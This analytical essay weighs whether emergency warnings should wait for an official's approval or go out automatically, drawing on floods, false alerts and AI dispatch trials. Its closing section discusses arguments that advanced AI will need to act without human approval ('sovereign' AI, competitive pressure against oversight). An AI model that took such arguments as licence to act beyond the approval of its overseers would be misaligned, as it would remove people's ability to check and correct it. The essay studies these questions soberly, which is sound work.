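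Finally, a faster CodeRED alert would still have reached only people who had signed up, and many of those in danger were visitors. Federal phone alerts need no registration, and the weather service sent them at 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03. Its local office labels every flash flood warning at least "considerable" so that they all go to phones. Even so, many survivors said they had received no warning, and phone reception along the river is poor.

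### Valencia, where the officials were awake

The flood in Valencia, Spain, on 29 October 2024 is a better example of officials delaying a warning. The national weather agency, AEMET, raised its warning to red, the highest level, before 8:00 a.m. The region's emergency committee met at 5:00 p.m., and the regional government sent its alert to phones at 8:11 p.m., after water had swept through several towns. More than 220 people died in the province.

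Several explanations for Kerr County don't apply here. Spain's alert system reaches every compatible phone in the chosen area without registration. The officials in charge of the alert were awake and in a meeting, with technical staff beside them, but for three hours they did not decide to send it.

In orders from 2025, the investigating judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, wrote that the alert was late and its content wrong. It told people to avoid travelling, which did little to help those on ground floors who needed to go upstairs. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies at the time of the flood, told the court that the message was a matter for technical staff, but the judge treated it as Pradas's decision. These are findings from a criminal investigation, not a verdict.

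Approval may not have taken all three hours, because the committee was also gathering reports, worrying about a dam and arguing over what to tell people. But a standing rule could have let the duty officer send a warning without waiting for the committee to agree. The rule would have needed a sensible text written in advance, since otherwise the officer would have sent the wrong advice sooner.

### Four ways to automate a yes

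The simplest remedy is to delegate the decision to someone of lower rank. With that authority, the Kerr County dispatcher could have sent the CodeRED alert herself. By the sheriff's account, this would have saved only a minute after a firefighter requested the alert. But it might have saved more time before the request, because she could have warned Hunt soon after the 3:30 call from the roof without waiting for a firefighter to ask. However, she might have phoned the sergeant anyway, for fear of being blamed for a mistake.

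A fixed trigger removes that worry by tying permission to a measurement, much as the Maeslant barrier's closure depends on a forecast water level. Suppose the county had authorised an alert to go out as soon as the gauge at Hunt reached flood stage, which happened at about 3:00. The weather service receives gauge readings every 15 minutes, after a delay of 6 or 7 minutes, so the trigger would have fired between about 3:06 and 3:22. That is at least 78 minutes before the earliest recorded time for the alert.

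The timing would have helped even if the trigger had only given the dispatchers permission to send the alert themselves. Between 1:14 and 3:30 they handled seven calls and 22 radio transmissions. They had time to send an alert at 3:22, but very little time an hour later.

With a veto window, a warning goes out unless an official objects in time, so it can be sent even if county officials are asleep. But somebody still has to request the alert, and in Kerr County nobody did until 4:22 a.m.

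The most ambitious remedy is an AI that judges whether the conditions for permission have been met. The county might authorise an alert for when homes near the river are clearly flooding, and let software decide when the reports are clear enough. A language model working from transcripts might recognise a call from a roof, which a gauge can't do. Dispatchers received the roof call at 3:30, reports of flooding at a group of riverside cabins from 3:50, and the Camp Mystic calls at 3:57. An AI might have granted permission at any point in that half hour, depending on how much evidence the county required and how well the software placed each caller on a map.

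| Remedy | What grants permission | When it might have done so in Kerr County |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A standing rule that lets the dispatcher decide | From 3:30, if she acted unprompted |
| Fixed trigger | A gauge reading | 3:06 to 3:22 |
| Five-minute veto window | Nobody objecting | 4:27 |
| AI judgement | Software that weighs the reports | 3:30 to 3:57 |

These times are hypothetical, and they benefit from hindsight, because flood stage at Hunt is an easy trigger to choose once we know the river kept rising. A county that chose its triggers beforehand would also issue unnecessary warnings on nights when the river rose a little and fell again. How many of those are worth accepting is a separate question.

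### What a five-minute veto window would have changed

With a veto window, the alert a firefighter requested at 4:22 would have gone out at 4:27 if nobody had objected. That is 67 minutes before the 5:34 message, but that message may have been a relayed federal warning rather than the alert the firefighter requested. In that case, the veto window would have saved 34 or 35 minutes if the county sent the requested alert at 5:01 or 5:02, and 13 minutes if it did so at 4:40.

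The sergeant approved the alert at 4:23, four minutes before a five-minute window would have granted permission, so the gain would not have come from faster permission either. The alert could have gone out at 4:27 only if the system had also sent it without waiting for a dispatcher. The system would then have been acting autonomously as well as granting permission automatically, and it would have needed a message ready to send, either dictated by the firefighter or drafted by software from his radio call. The time saved would have come from shortening q and s, the parts of the delay that automating permission does not change.

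The number of lives saved can't be calculated from these figures, because records don't show which of the 1,113 recipients were in danger, how many were asleep, or how many had already received the federal alert at 4:03. The river at Hunt had reached its "major" flood level by about 4:00. At 4:24 a deputy reported hearing children screaming in the water. The Hunt fire chief, who says he asked for the CodeRED alert, had tried to drive to his station and found water across the road in both directions.

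An earlier message might even have harmed some people. CBS News describes a mother and her 15-year-old son who tried to escape by truck, had to abandon it, and survived by clinging to trees. Someone upstairs who obeyed an instruction to evacuate could have been worse off than someone who slept through the alert. An alert at 3:15 would have had a better chance of helping than one at 4:27, but to estimate how many people it would have saved, we would need to know where each victim was and when the water cut off the way out.

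### Rules that already grant permission

Fire services have automated one kind of permission for decades. Under ordinary mutual aid, a chief who needs another engine asks a neighbouring department, which may refuse. Under automatic mutual aid, the departments sign an agreement in advance and the dispatch centre sends the nearest suitable engine, whichever town owns it. Departments around Phoenix, Arizona, have long worked this way.

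Suppose a town's own engine is 10 minutes from a fire and the neighbour's is 6 minutes away. If getting approval for the neighbour's engine takes 5 minutes, it arrives after 11, so the town does better to send its own and gains nothing from having found a closer one. Under an automatic aid agreement, no request is needed and the neighbour's engine arrives after 6. The agreement also settles in advance the kind of dispute between two chiefs that a resource matching tool can't resolve.

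Agencies that have agreed to help each other still need a way to alert everyone at once. Heald & Heritage's *After Action Review* (2026), on the response to the July 2025 floods in Burnet County, Texas, found that the county had no established protocol for notifying all its mutual aid agencies simultaneously when it declared the most serious kind of emergency. A slow chain of phone calls may delay willing neighbours as much as an argument over whether to help would.

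Automatic aid covers a decision that departments make often and can easily reverse, since the neighbour's engine turns round if it isn't needed. The long use of automatic aid shows that chiefs will give up the right to refuse for decisions like this, but it doesn't show that they would do the same for the evacuation of a town.

The best statistical evidence on rule-based permission comes from Fonden, a Mexican disaster fund that paid to rebuild public infrastructure and low-income housing. After heavy rain, a municipality qualified if the rainfall had passed a threshold set from local records, so officials in the capital had less room to reward their friends or put off a decision. *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) compared municipalities just above the threshold with others just below it. Since the two groups had had almost the same weather, any later difference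 between them was probably due to the fund. Lights at night, measured by satellite as a sign of economic activity, recovered more strongly where the fund had paid.

This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence for automating permission, because the municipalities below the threshold got no money from the fund, rather than the same money after a slower decision. Reconstruction also takes months, so a rule that saves three weeks there is little guide to one meant to save ten minutes. A rule also binds officials only as long as they choose to keep it, and Mexico's Congress voted to abolish the fund in 2020. Humanitarian agencies have extended the idea to forecasts, releasing aid when a predicted flood or drought passes an agreed level.

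Kerr County faced a test of sorts when it flooded again in July 2026, and at least one person died. Officials said they sent their first alert at 1:36 a.m. and 59 CodeRED notifications in all, according to KPRC's *'We were ready to go'* (2026). Three new sirens sounded under the county's protocols, but none sounded on the river's North Fork, where the water stayed too low to trigger them.

The improvement can't be credited to the protocols alone. The county had opened its command post on the Tuesday evening, more than a day before the worst of the flood, and nearby communities had already been flooding for about two days, which gave the state time to move crews into place. It is also unclear how automatic the sirens were. Two weeks earlier, Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026) had reported that the rules for activating them were a "work in progress". The new coordinator,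 Shorey Harmon, said he would decide based on gauges and weather service reports. This time the coordinator was awake, but if he decided when to sound the sirens, the county still relied on one official's judgement.

### Where a rule fails

A rule written in advance covers only the situations its writers thought of. In 2025 the South Fork of the Guadalupe had no gauge upstream of Hunt, so a trigger based on the Hunt gauge would have responded to water that had already passed Camp Mystic. The gauge also stopped recording at 5:10, when the river was at its highest. A rule that sends an alert when the reading exceeds a set level does nothing if there is no reading, unless its writers thought to treat a missing reading as a sign of danger.

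Rules also tend to be written for the last disaster. Kerr County put its first sirens in the west, near the youth camps, where the 2025 flood had killed so many people. A state representative said the camps near Hunt had limited flooding in 2026 compared with places downstream. An official who sees a flood taking an unexpected course can change her plan that night, but a trigger stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

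The strongest reason to prefer an AI that judges conditions over a gauge is that it might cope better with surprises. It could notice that calls were coming from a part of the river with no instruments. But the county would find the AI much harder to check in advance. Officials can debate whether ten feet is the right level for an alert far more easily than how a language model will treat a garbled call from a campsite that shares its name with one in the next county.

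Equipment can fail under any of the four remedies. KSAT's *CodeRED experiencing 'cyber incident' resulting in service outage* (2025) reports that a "cyber incident" took CodeRED out of service across the country in November 2025, and that the sheriff's office said it was relying on the federal alert system instead. During that outage, a trigger connected only to CodeRED could have authorized a message but not sent it.

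### Who answers for an automatic yes

Officials remain responsible when a rule gives the permission. With delegation or a fixed trigger, it is fairly clear that the officials who chose the person or the threshold should be questioned. Responsibility is less clear with a veto window. If an officer sleeps through her five minutes and a needless warning sends people onto flooded roads, a court would have to decide whether to blame her, the person who made the request, or the county that counted silence as consent. The Valencia investigation shows how hard it can be to establish who had the authority to send an alert, even among people who were in the same room.

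Texas law also reserves evacuation orders for local officials, so a county could not give that power to software just by buying it. Warnings are easier to hand over. The CodeRED message told people in Hunt to "evacuate", though a sergeant approved it while the county judge was asleep. It could serve as urgent advice without being a formal order, and the difference hardly matters to someone standing in rising water.

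Even AI that only advises may need a legal basis before officials will use it. Sujit Mohanty of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction told an AI summit in February 2026 that a district magistrate deciding whom to evacuate can't simply rely on an app. Without legal backing and policies that allow it, he said, such "glorious apps will sit there as dashboards" (Business Standard, *AI usage in disaster management needs legal framework*). This was an experienced official's opinion, and he gave no count of unused tools. But it points to a weakness in the case for coordination aids, which depends on officials being free to act on better information. A magistrate who could lose her post for trusting a flood model may delay an evacuation until she sees the flooding herself.

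### How much of this needs AI

Delegation, triggers and veto windows don't require AI. A county can delegate authority with a signed memo, and it can set up triggers and veto windows with a gauge, a timer and ordinary software. Legislators at the Kerr County hearing showed interest in alerts that go out automatically as a river rises, which would require more gauges but not a more capable model. Some of the cheapest remedies involve no automation. Texas could require training for all its local emergency coordinators, which it still doesn't do, and a county can ask someone to stay awake when the weather service issues a flood watch.

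AI becomes necessary only when a gauge can't measure the condition for permission, such as whether a dozen frightened callers are describing one flooded campsite or three. Even then, the county could have software read the calls, draft the alert and show it to a dispatcher who has the authority to send it. That combines delegation with a coordination aid. The alert seems to have been delayed after 4:23 because two busy people had no time to write it, and a ready draft would have addressed that problem. It would have failed only if they were also too busy to read the draft and press a button. That is possible with a radio message or a call every 12 or 13 seconds, and on such a night a system that sends the warning itself has a real advantage.

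## Whether human approval prevents more harm than it causes by delay

A system that acts without an official's approval responds faster to every real danger, but it also acts on false alarms that the official would have rejected. Which effect matters more depends on how often the danger is real, how much harm the delay causes, and how well the official can tell a real danger from a false one.

### Weighing the wait against the false alarms

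Suppose software has detected what looks like a flood above the trailer park and has an evacuation warning ready. It can send the warning at once or hold it until the duty officer approves it. Six quantities determine which is better:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- D is the harm added by waiting for approval when the danger is real.
- m is the share of real dangers that the officer wrongly rejects.
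- H is the harm of taking no action against a real danger.
- c is the share of false alarms that the officer catches.
- F is the harm of a false action, such as emptying the park on a dry night.

D and H count only the harm that an immediate warning would have prevented. If the software acts without approval, the only avoidable harm comes from false alarms, and on average it is (1 − p)F. If the software waits, the officer approves a share 1 − m of the real warnings, each at a cost of D, and rejects the rest, each at a cost of H. She also lets through a share 1 − c of the false alarms. The average harm is then

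p[(1 − m)D + mH] + (1 − p)(1 − c)F.

Acting without approval is better when it does less harm than waiting. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − c)F from both totals leaves

p[(1 − m)D + mH] > (1 − p)cF.

The left side is the harm that approval does, through delay and wrong refusals. The right side is the harm it prevents.

This example uses invented values: D = 10, m = 0, c = 0.8 and F = 5. If the danger is real 60% of the time, the left side is 6 and the right side is 1.6, so the software should act at once. If the danger is real only 5% of the time, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 3.8, so it should wait. The two sides are equal when p is about 29%.

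Setting m to zero overstates the officer's judgment, because it assumes she never rejects a warning that people needed. If she wrongly rejects one in twenty warnings of real danger and H is 100, the break-even point falls to about 22%, so rare refusals can matter as much as routine delay when the danger is deadly.

The inequality omits the corrections an official may make to a warning, such as telling people to go upstairs instead of leaving. It also covers only the dangers that the software flags, so somebody still has to notice the ones the software misses.

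Nobody appears to have measured all six quantities for a public warning. D, H and F are especially hard to measure because doing so requires putting deaths, injuries, lost sleep and lost trust on one scale. The best measurements of p, m, c and the length of the delay come from a trial of AI in emergency calls about cardiac arrest. For evacuation alerts, the evidence on c and F comes mostly from individual mistakes.

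### Could a second person have stopped these false alerts?

On 9 January 2025, while fires burned across Los Angeles County, the county sent an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire to nearly 10 million people instead of to one part of the San Fernando Valley. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that, according to a congressional inquiry, officials had coded the alert for the right area, but the location data failed to save in the federal alert channel. Genasys, which supplied the software, thought a network disruption might have caused the failure.

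Even a careful approver could not have caught this mistake. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congressman Robert Garcia, who led the inquiry, that it knew of no obvious fault on the screen while staff were drafting and sending the message. A second officer would have seen a correctly drawn area and approved it, so c was zero for this fault.

A software check might have worked better. The Long Beach Post reports that Genasys failed to notify the county that the target area was missing. The company has since added a warning for users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. That should help if the software checks what the federal channel has received, but not if it checks only what the user drew.

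Requiring approval would almost certainly have stopped the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) describes the events as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, reported them to the Senate. The state's emergency agency was running a drill at a change of shift. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One employee, who later wrote that he had believed the attack was real, sent a live alert to the whole state. His supervisor had assumed that the previous shift would run the drill and was out of the room.

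Nobody else on duty shared the employee's mistake, so McGinnis concluded that a second officer's signature would have prevented the alert. The check had to come before he sent it, because phone companies passed the alert on within seconds and have no discretion under the system to question one. Fowlkes (2018) reported in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the agency had begun requiring two people to sign off on every test and live alert.

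| False alert | What went wrong | Would a second person have caught it? | Minutes until a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, missile, 2018 | An employee mistook a drill for an attack | Yes, according to the FCC | 38 |
| Ontario, nuclear plant, 2020 | A duty officer made an error | Unclear | 108 |
| Los Angeles County, wildfire, 2025 | Software lost the target area | No | Within 20 |

The Ontario figures come from Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, who describe an alert about a nuclear plant where nothing had happened. People sent all three alerts, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI would be wrong. But they suggest that c depends on the kind of mistake, because a second person helps when the first has misunderstood the situation but not when both are looking at the same misleading screen.

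An approver may also lack the knowledge to spot an error. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Grist reports that he had made the graphic with an AI chatbot and that it was inaccurate. He was the person checking the chatbot's work, and he approved it. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk to their county. The graphic showed what he wanted, so he had little reason to question it. A meteorologist would have been a better approver, even if the review took longer.

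### What a false alert costs

Part of F is the fear and disruption people suffer until they learn an alert is wrong. In Hawaii this lasted much longer than necessary. According to MPR News (2018), the agency told the governor at 8:09 a.m., two minutes after sending the alert, that it was false. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor didn't repeat it until 8:24 because, he said, he didn't know his Twitter password. The correction reached phones and broadcasters through the alert system at 8:45. McGinnis says the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

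A quick correction can therefore partly replace approval. Suppose most of F builds up while people still believe the alert, and a prepared correction cuts F from 5 to 1. With the other invented values unchanged, the break-even point falls from 29% to about 7%. The agency could then act without approval on much weaker evidence, because it could undo most of the harm. This works only for actions that can be undone. A correction can't help someone who has already crashed while driving away.

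People may keep receiving a mistaken alert even after a prompt correction. Los Angeles County cancelled its alert and sent a second message, but some phones kept receiving old warnings for days. ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes a message in which staff said all their efforts to control the error had failed. The county told Garcia that phone network equipment, which neither the county nor Genasys controlled, had probably sent stored messages when it regained power.

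Better wording also reduces F. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) blamed vague wording as well as software. If a warning names a neighbourhood, people elsewhere know they can ignore it, even if it is sent to their phones by mistake.

The other part of F is lost trust, which could be the larger part. Fowlkes told Congress that the Hawaii alert had damaged the credibility of warnings, but she gave no measurement. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* says officials broadly acknowledged that the Los Angeles error made later alerts less credible. They made this judgement during a week of fires and didn't compare how many people obeyed alerts before and after the error.

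The loss from a false alert depends on how many people ignore the next real warning because of it. If the false alert makes one person in a hundred stay home who would otherwise have left, and the next fire requires 20,000 people to evacuate, then 200 more people stay behind. If it changes nobody's behaviour, this part of F is zero. Both are possible, and which one we assume can reverse the inequality.

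The effect is hard to measure in Los Angeles because nearly everyone in the county received the alert, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could compare residents near the county line with neighbours just outside it the next time both have to evacuate. They would need records of who left, since people asked months later may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible.

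The mudslide in Montecito, California, shows how hard it is to separate mistrust from other reasons people don't evacuate. Grist reports that it killed 23 people a few weeks after the 2017 Thomas Fire, and that some residents didn't want to evacuate a second time in a month. But the fire had been real, so the first evacuation was not a false alarm. The county had also described the area as a "voluntary" evacuation zone, which many residents took to mean they could stay.

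### Did an AI outperform people with disaster experience?

The case against human approval would be much stronger if AI made better decisions than the people who check it. A study from Cranfield University in England appears to show this. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report that their AI was right 88% of the time and human operators 63.3% of the time, a gap of about 25 percentage points. They describe the AI as 38.93% more accurate, which is the relative difference.

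Each scenario consisted of five labelling tasks:

1. Decide whether a tweet and its picture are informative about a disaster.
2. Say what they show, such as affected people or damaged infrastructure.
3. Judge whether the damage is severe.
4. Judge the damage in a satellite image.
5. Judge the damage in a drone image.

The tweets came from seven disasters in 2017. At each step the AI or the person could ask for another example instead of answering. Nobody sent a team, ordered an evacuation or approved anyone else's decision, and nobody suffered from a delay.

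The researchers recruited the 61 participants through social media and personal contacts. Thirty were volunteers, 19 were disaster victims and only 12 were "stakeholders", meaning people involved in rescue or relief operations. The stakeholders were right 65.2% of the time and the victims 65.8%, so experience of relief work made no visible difference to accuracy, perhaps because the task had little to do with relief work.

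The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the label in the dataset, but some labels followed odd conventions. To simplify training, they treated minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. The AI learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the participants had a short tutorial. A participant who correctly recognised minor damage could still be marked wrong. Dcruz and colleagues also acknowledge that the crowdsourced labels on the tweets are noisy.

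The participants also worked from different information than the AI that made the decisions. They saw the examples without any scores, while the AI received only the scores that separate image and text classifiers gave each example. Choosing the label with the highest score gave 82% accuracy, so most of the AI's advantage over people came from classifiers trained on the same datasets. The study did not test people who could see the scores, as they would with a coordination aid.

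Some of the reported results also conflict. Dcruz and colleagues write that the AI scored the maximum of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but they give its average score as 1.4. Even if it had scored the minimum of −5 in all the others, the average would have been about 4.6.

An experiment like this can show whether a machine sorts old images and tweets more consistently than people do. At most, it estimates p for similar material. It can't show how many real floods an emergency manager would dismiss or how many false alarms she would catch, because she can phone a deputy at the river, which the participants could not do.

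*Artificial Intelligence or Human Decision-making*, by Milić, Bilić and Janeš, offers even less evidence. It recommends combining AI with human oversight in earthquake response, but states that no data were analysed. It cites accounts of the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, in which over-centralised approvals delayed work in the field. Those accounts show that the harm from delay can be large, but not how often it is.

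### AI alerts about cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatch provides much better evidence, because dispatchers make real decisions under time pressure and researchers can later check those decisions against Denmark's national register of cardiac arrests. A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions at once, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says and then tell the caller how to start compressions.

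Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the words so far, and it raised an alert if the chance passed a threshold. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged call either to a group where the dispatcher saw the alert and could follow or ignore it, or to a group where the system recorded the alert but hid it from the dispatcher.

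The alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The AI alone would have done better at recognising cardiac arrests. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests that it had flagged on their screens, and on average it flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before they recognised it, but it was often wrong. Blomberg and colleagues' counts correspond roughly to the terms of the approval inequality, though they did not set out to test it.

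| Term | Closest measurement in Copenhagen |
|---|---|
| p | 17.8% of the AI's alerts were true |
| D | Recognition came about 20 seconds after the alert |
| m | Dispatchers missed 22 of 318 real arrests, or 7% |
| c | Dispatchers gave less than a full response to 1,519 of 4,283 false alerts, or 35% |
| F | Following every alert would have sent out 2.7% more ambulances |

The figure for c combines both groups, so it includes calls in which the dispatcher never saw an alert. H is omitted because the trial did not measure how much worse patients did when a dispatcher missed their cardiac arrest.

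Across both groups, following every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 unneeded responses for each extra arrest recognised. Automatic dispatch would be better if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as sending an unneeded full response, even without counting the 20 seconds. That seems likely while ambulances are available. But a full response in Copenhagen also includes a vehicle staffed by a doctor, and if an unneeded trip keeps the doctor from someone who is dying, it could do as much harm as missing an arrest.

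Sending an ambulance automatically would also bring only part of the benefit, because someone still has to persuade the caller to start chest compressions. Dispatchers who saw the alerts started giving instructions for compressions in 65% of calls, compared with 62% for those who didn't, and this difference could also be due to chance.

The trial does not rule out that the alerts helped. Its designers wanted to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. A standard calculation puts the true effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike.

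The AI was also unavailable for a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small. A service that relied on it to send ambulances would have needed dispatchers to cover those calls. Such a service could send a full response if either the AI or the dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher could then add a response that the AI had missed but could not block one, much like the staff who back up the Maeslant Barrier.

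### When people make an AI's decisions worse

The Copenhagen result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments on different tasks, the researchers expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

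People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). An AI coordination aid would therefore probably help an emergency manager who now works without AI. But if the AI is already more accurate than she is, requiring her approval may make decisions less accurate as well as slower.

Combining people and AI beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with AI. The AI alone was also right 73% of the time in classifying birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%.

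If the AI's errors and the people's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Together they came close to that ceiling for birds but fell far short for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review will also struggle to tell when the AI has missed one.

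These experiments tested AI from 2023 or earlier, and later models are much more capable. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, human approval could start to worsen results on tasks where it used to help. But most of the experiments had people and AI make a whole decision using much the same information. Emergency managers often have information that no model has been given, such as which bridge has closed, so they could remain useful even if a model interprets the information it has better than they do.

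A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their results were slightly positive but too few to rely on.

Disaster agencies already have examples of people improving an AI system's judgement without having to approve each result. Domfeh and Dancy describe AIDR, a platform that sorts tweets during a crisis. Volunteers label a small sample, the model learns from their labels and sorts the rest, and the volunteers label more as events change.

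People and AI may work together better on writing than on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found a small gain for tasks that involved creating something (0.19), though it could be due to chance. Grist describes a flood alert from San Juan County, New Mexico, that misspelled "breached" and didn't say where the flooding was. A model from EM1, a company that sells AI to emergency managers, rewrote the alert in seconds, adding clear instructions and leaving blanks for a local official to fill in the location and evacuation area. EM1's executives say the model writes better than almost any emergency manager, but no agency yet uses it to automate extreme weather alerts.

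### Ignored advice and over-reliance

People may ignore an AI's advice when it is right, which raises m, or accept it when it is wrong, which lowers c. Researchers call accepting too much advice over-reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people who over-rely on an AI treat its suggestion as a strong guide and stop looking for other information.

Copenhagen's dispatchers had good reason to discount their AI, which gave four or five false alerts for every true one. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alerts also came with no explanation that a dispatcher could check against what the caller was saying. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when alerts were hidden. They seem to have listened to the caller and reached their own conclusion,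 much as they would have without the AI.

A very accurate system probably creates the opposite problem. If only one alert in a hundred is false, an officer's review is useful only for that one. But after approving 99 in a row without finding anything wrong, she may approve the false one out of habit, especially if colleagues have complained about earlier delays.

Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. An explanation may help someone find an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Domfeh and Dancy report a better result from Rastogi and colleagues, who combined explanations with extra time for decisions where the AI had low confidence. People then moved further from the AI's wrong answers, and the joint accuracy of people and AI improved.

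Extra time is only worth having if the danger allows it. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, 15 more seconds raised the share of wrong AI predictions that people rejected by 19 percentage points. If an officer approving alerts improved by the same amount, the extra time would be worthwhile when

p × (harm from 15 more seconds) < (1 − p) × 0.19 × F.

With p at 60% and F at 5, the delay is justified only if it does less than about 0.63 units of harm. If waiting 40 minutes to warn of a flood does 10 units of harm, and the harm builds up evenly, 15 seconds does about 0.06, so the officer should take the 15 seconds. Before an earthquake, the same delay could use up most of the warning time.

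### When an approver adds accuracy

An approver has to be better than chance at telling real dangers from false ones. Suppose she rejects the same share r of both, so that m and c both equal r. The average harm with her approval is

(1 − r)[(1 − p)F + pD] + r × pH.

This harm is a weighted average of the harm from acting late on everything and the harm from never acting. It can't be lower than the harm from the better of two rules, always acting at once or never acting. However carefully the officer reads each request, the county would do at least as well by following the better rule without her. An officer who approves everything (r = 0) adds only delay.

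An approver who does better than chance usually has information that the system or the first person didn't have. The second officer in Hawaii would have known that the attack was a drill. A duty officer at the trailer park can ask a deputy whether the river is really rising or the gauge has jammed. In both cases, one question that might take less than a minute could separate a real danger from a false one. In Los Angeles, a second person looking at the same screen would have found nothing.

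Human approval is most useful when false alarms are common, mistakes are harmful and hard to undo, and the approver can check independent evidence before the danger arrives. Evacuating a large hospital because of a single flood gauge reading meets all these conditions. Approval is least useful when the system is usually right, the action is easy to reverse, and the approver has only seconds to decide using the same data. The clearest case is braking a train before an earthquake.

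Flood and fire warnings fall between these extremes, and whether approval is worth the delay may change during one night. When a river first starts to rise, an officer can spend five minutes checking by telephone with little added risk. Two hours later she may have forty calls waiting, so she takes longer to approve each warning and checks it less well. The danger is also much more likely to be real by then. All three changes favour letting the AI send warnings without her approval. A county's plan could require approval for the first warning about a river but let later ones go out without it.

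A county could estimate the delay, m and p from records of how long each approval took, which requests an official refused, and what happened afterwards. Real false alarms may be too rare to estimate c usefully, but trainers could add invented ones to exercises and count how many the officer stops. The exercises should also include real dangers that look doubtful, because an officer who expects a trick could score perfectly on the false alarms by refusing everything.

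## What disasters can show about claims that advanced AI must act autonomously

During a flood, waiting for an official's approval may be reasonable at midnight but too slow by three in the morning. Some writers on advanced AI go further, arguing that as machines become faster and more capable, any system that requires a person to approve each action will eventually be too slow to keep.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

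Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI that far exceeds human ability. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises the forms he thought such an AI might take. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-term.

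An oracle would tell the duty officer when the water will reach the lowest homes in the trailer park. A genie told to evacuate the park would choose the routes, book the buses, send the messages and then stop. A sovereign with a standing mandate to protect the county from floods would decide for itself whether to evacuate anyone.

An oracle is a coordination aid, and a sovereign is an autonomous actor. A genie is harder to classify because a person gives the command but doesn't approve the steps. Bostrom thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small. A genie told to keep the county safe until further notice would in practice be a sovereign. He also doubted that sovereigns are clearly the most dangerous form, partly because the others may depend on a single person.

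Grace adds the argument that slow approval favours sovereigns. Someone has to be there to instruct a genie and consent to what it does. This causes little delay if that person checks on it once a day, but it could slow the system enormously if they have to understand every choice. Even if the delay is minor compared with a catastrophe, Grace writes, it may leave supervised systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones.

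Gwern Branwen uses Amdahl's law to make a similar point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the time. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to plan an evacuation and an official takes ten minutes to review the plan. Removing the review makes the process twice as fast. If a better AI plans in six seconds and the review still takes ten minutes, removing the review makes the process 101 times as fast.

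Grace and Branwen describe a competitive pressure, which is different from recommending that people give in to it. Branwen aims to show that forbidding AI to act won't last as a safety measure. Disasters provide little evidence about this pressure, because a county that waits for approval doesn't lose customers to one that acts without it.

Disasters can better test a separate claim, that people will need AI to act alone because nothing slower could protect them. A contributor to *Drexler on AI Risk*, for example, argues that if everyone can use very powerful AI, protective systems will have to stop the few who would use it to cause a catastrophe, and that those systems will eventually have to make decisions on their own.

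### What the claim needs

The claim that people need AI to act alone holds only when three conditions are met together:

1. The harm arrives faster than people can decide.
2. No trigger fixed in advance would serve.
3. The AI's judgement is reliable enough to go unchecked.

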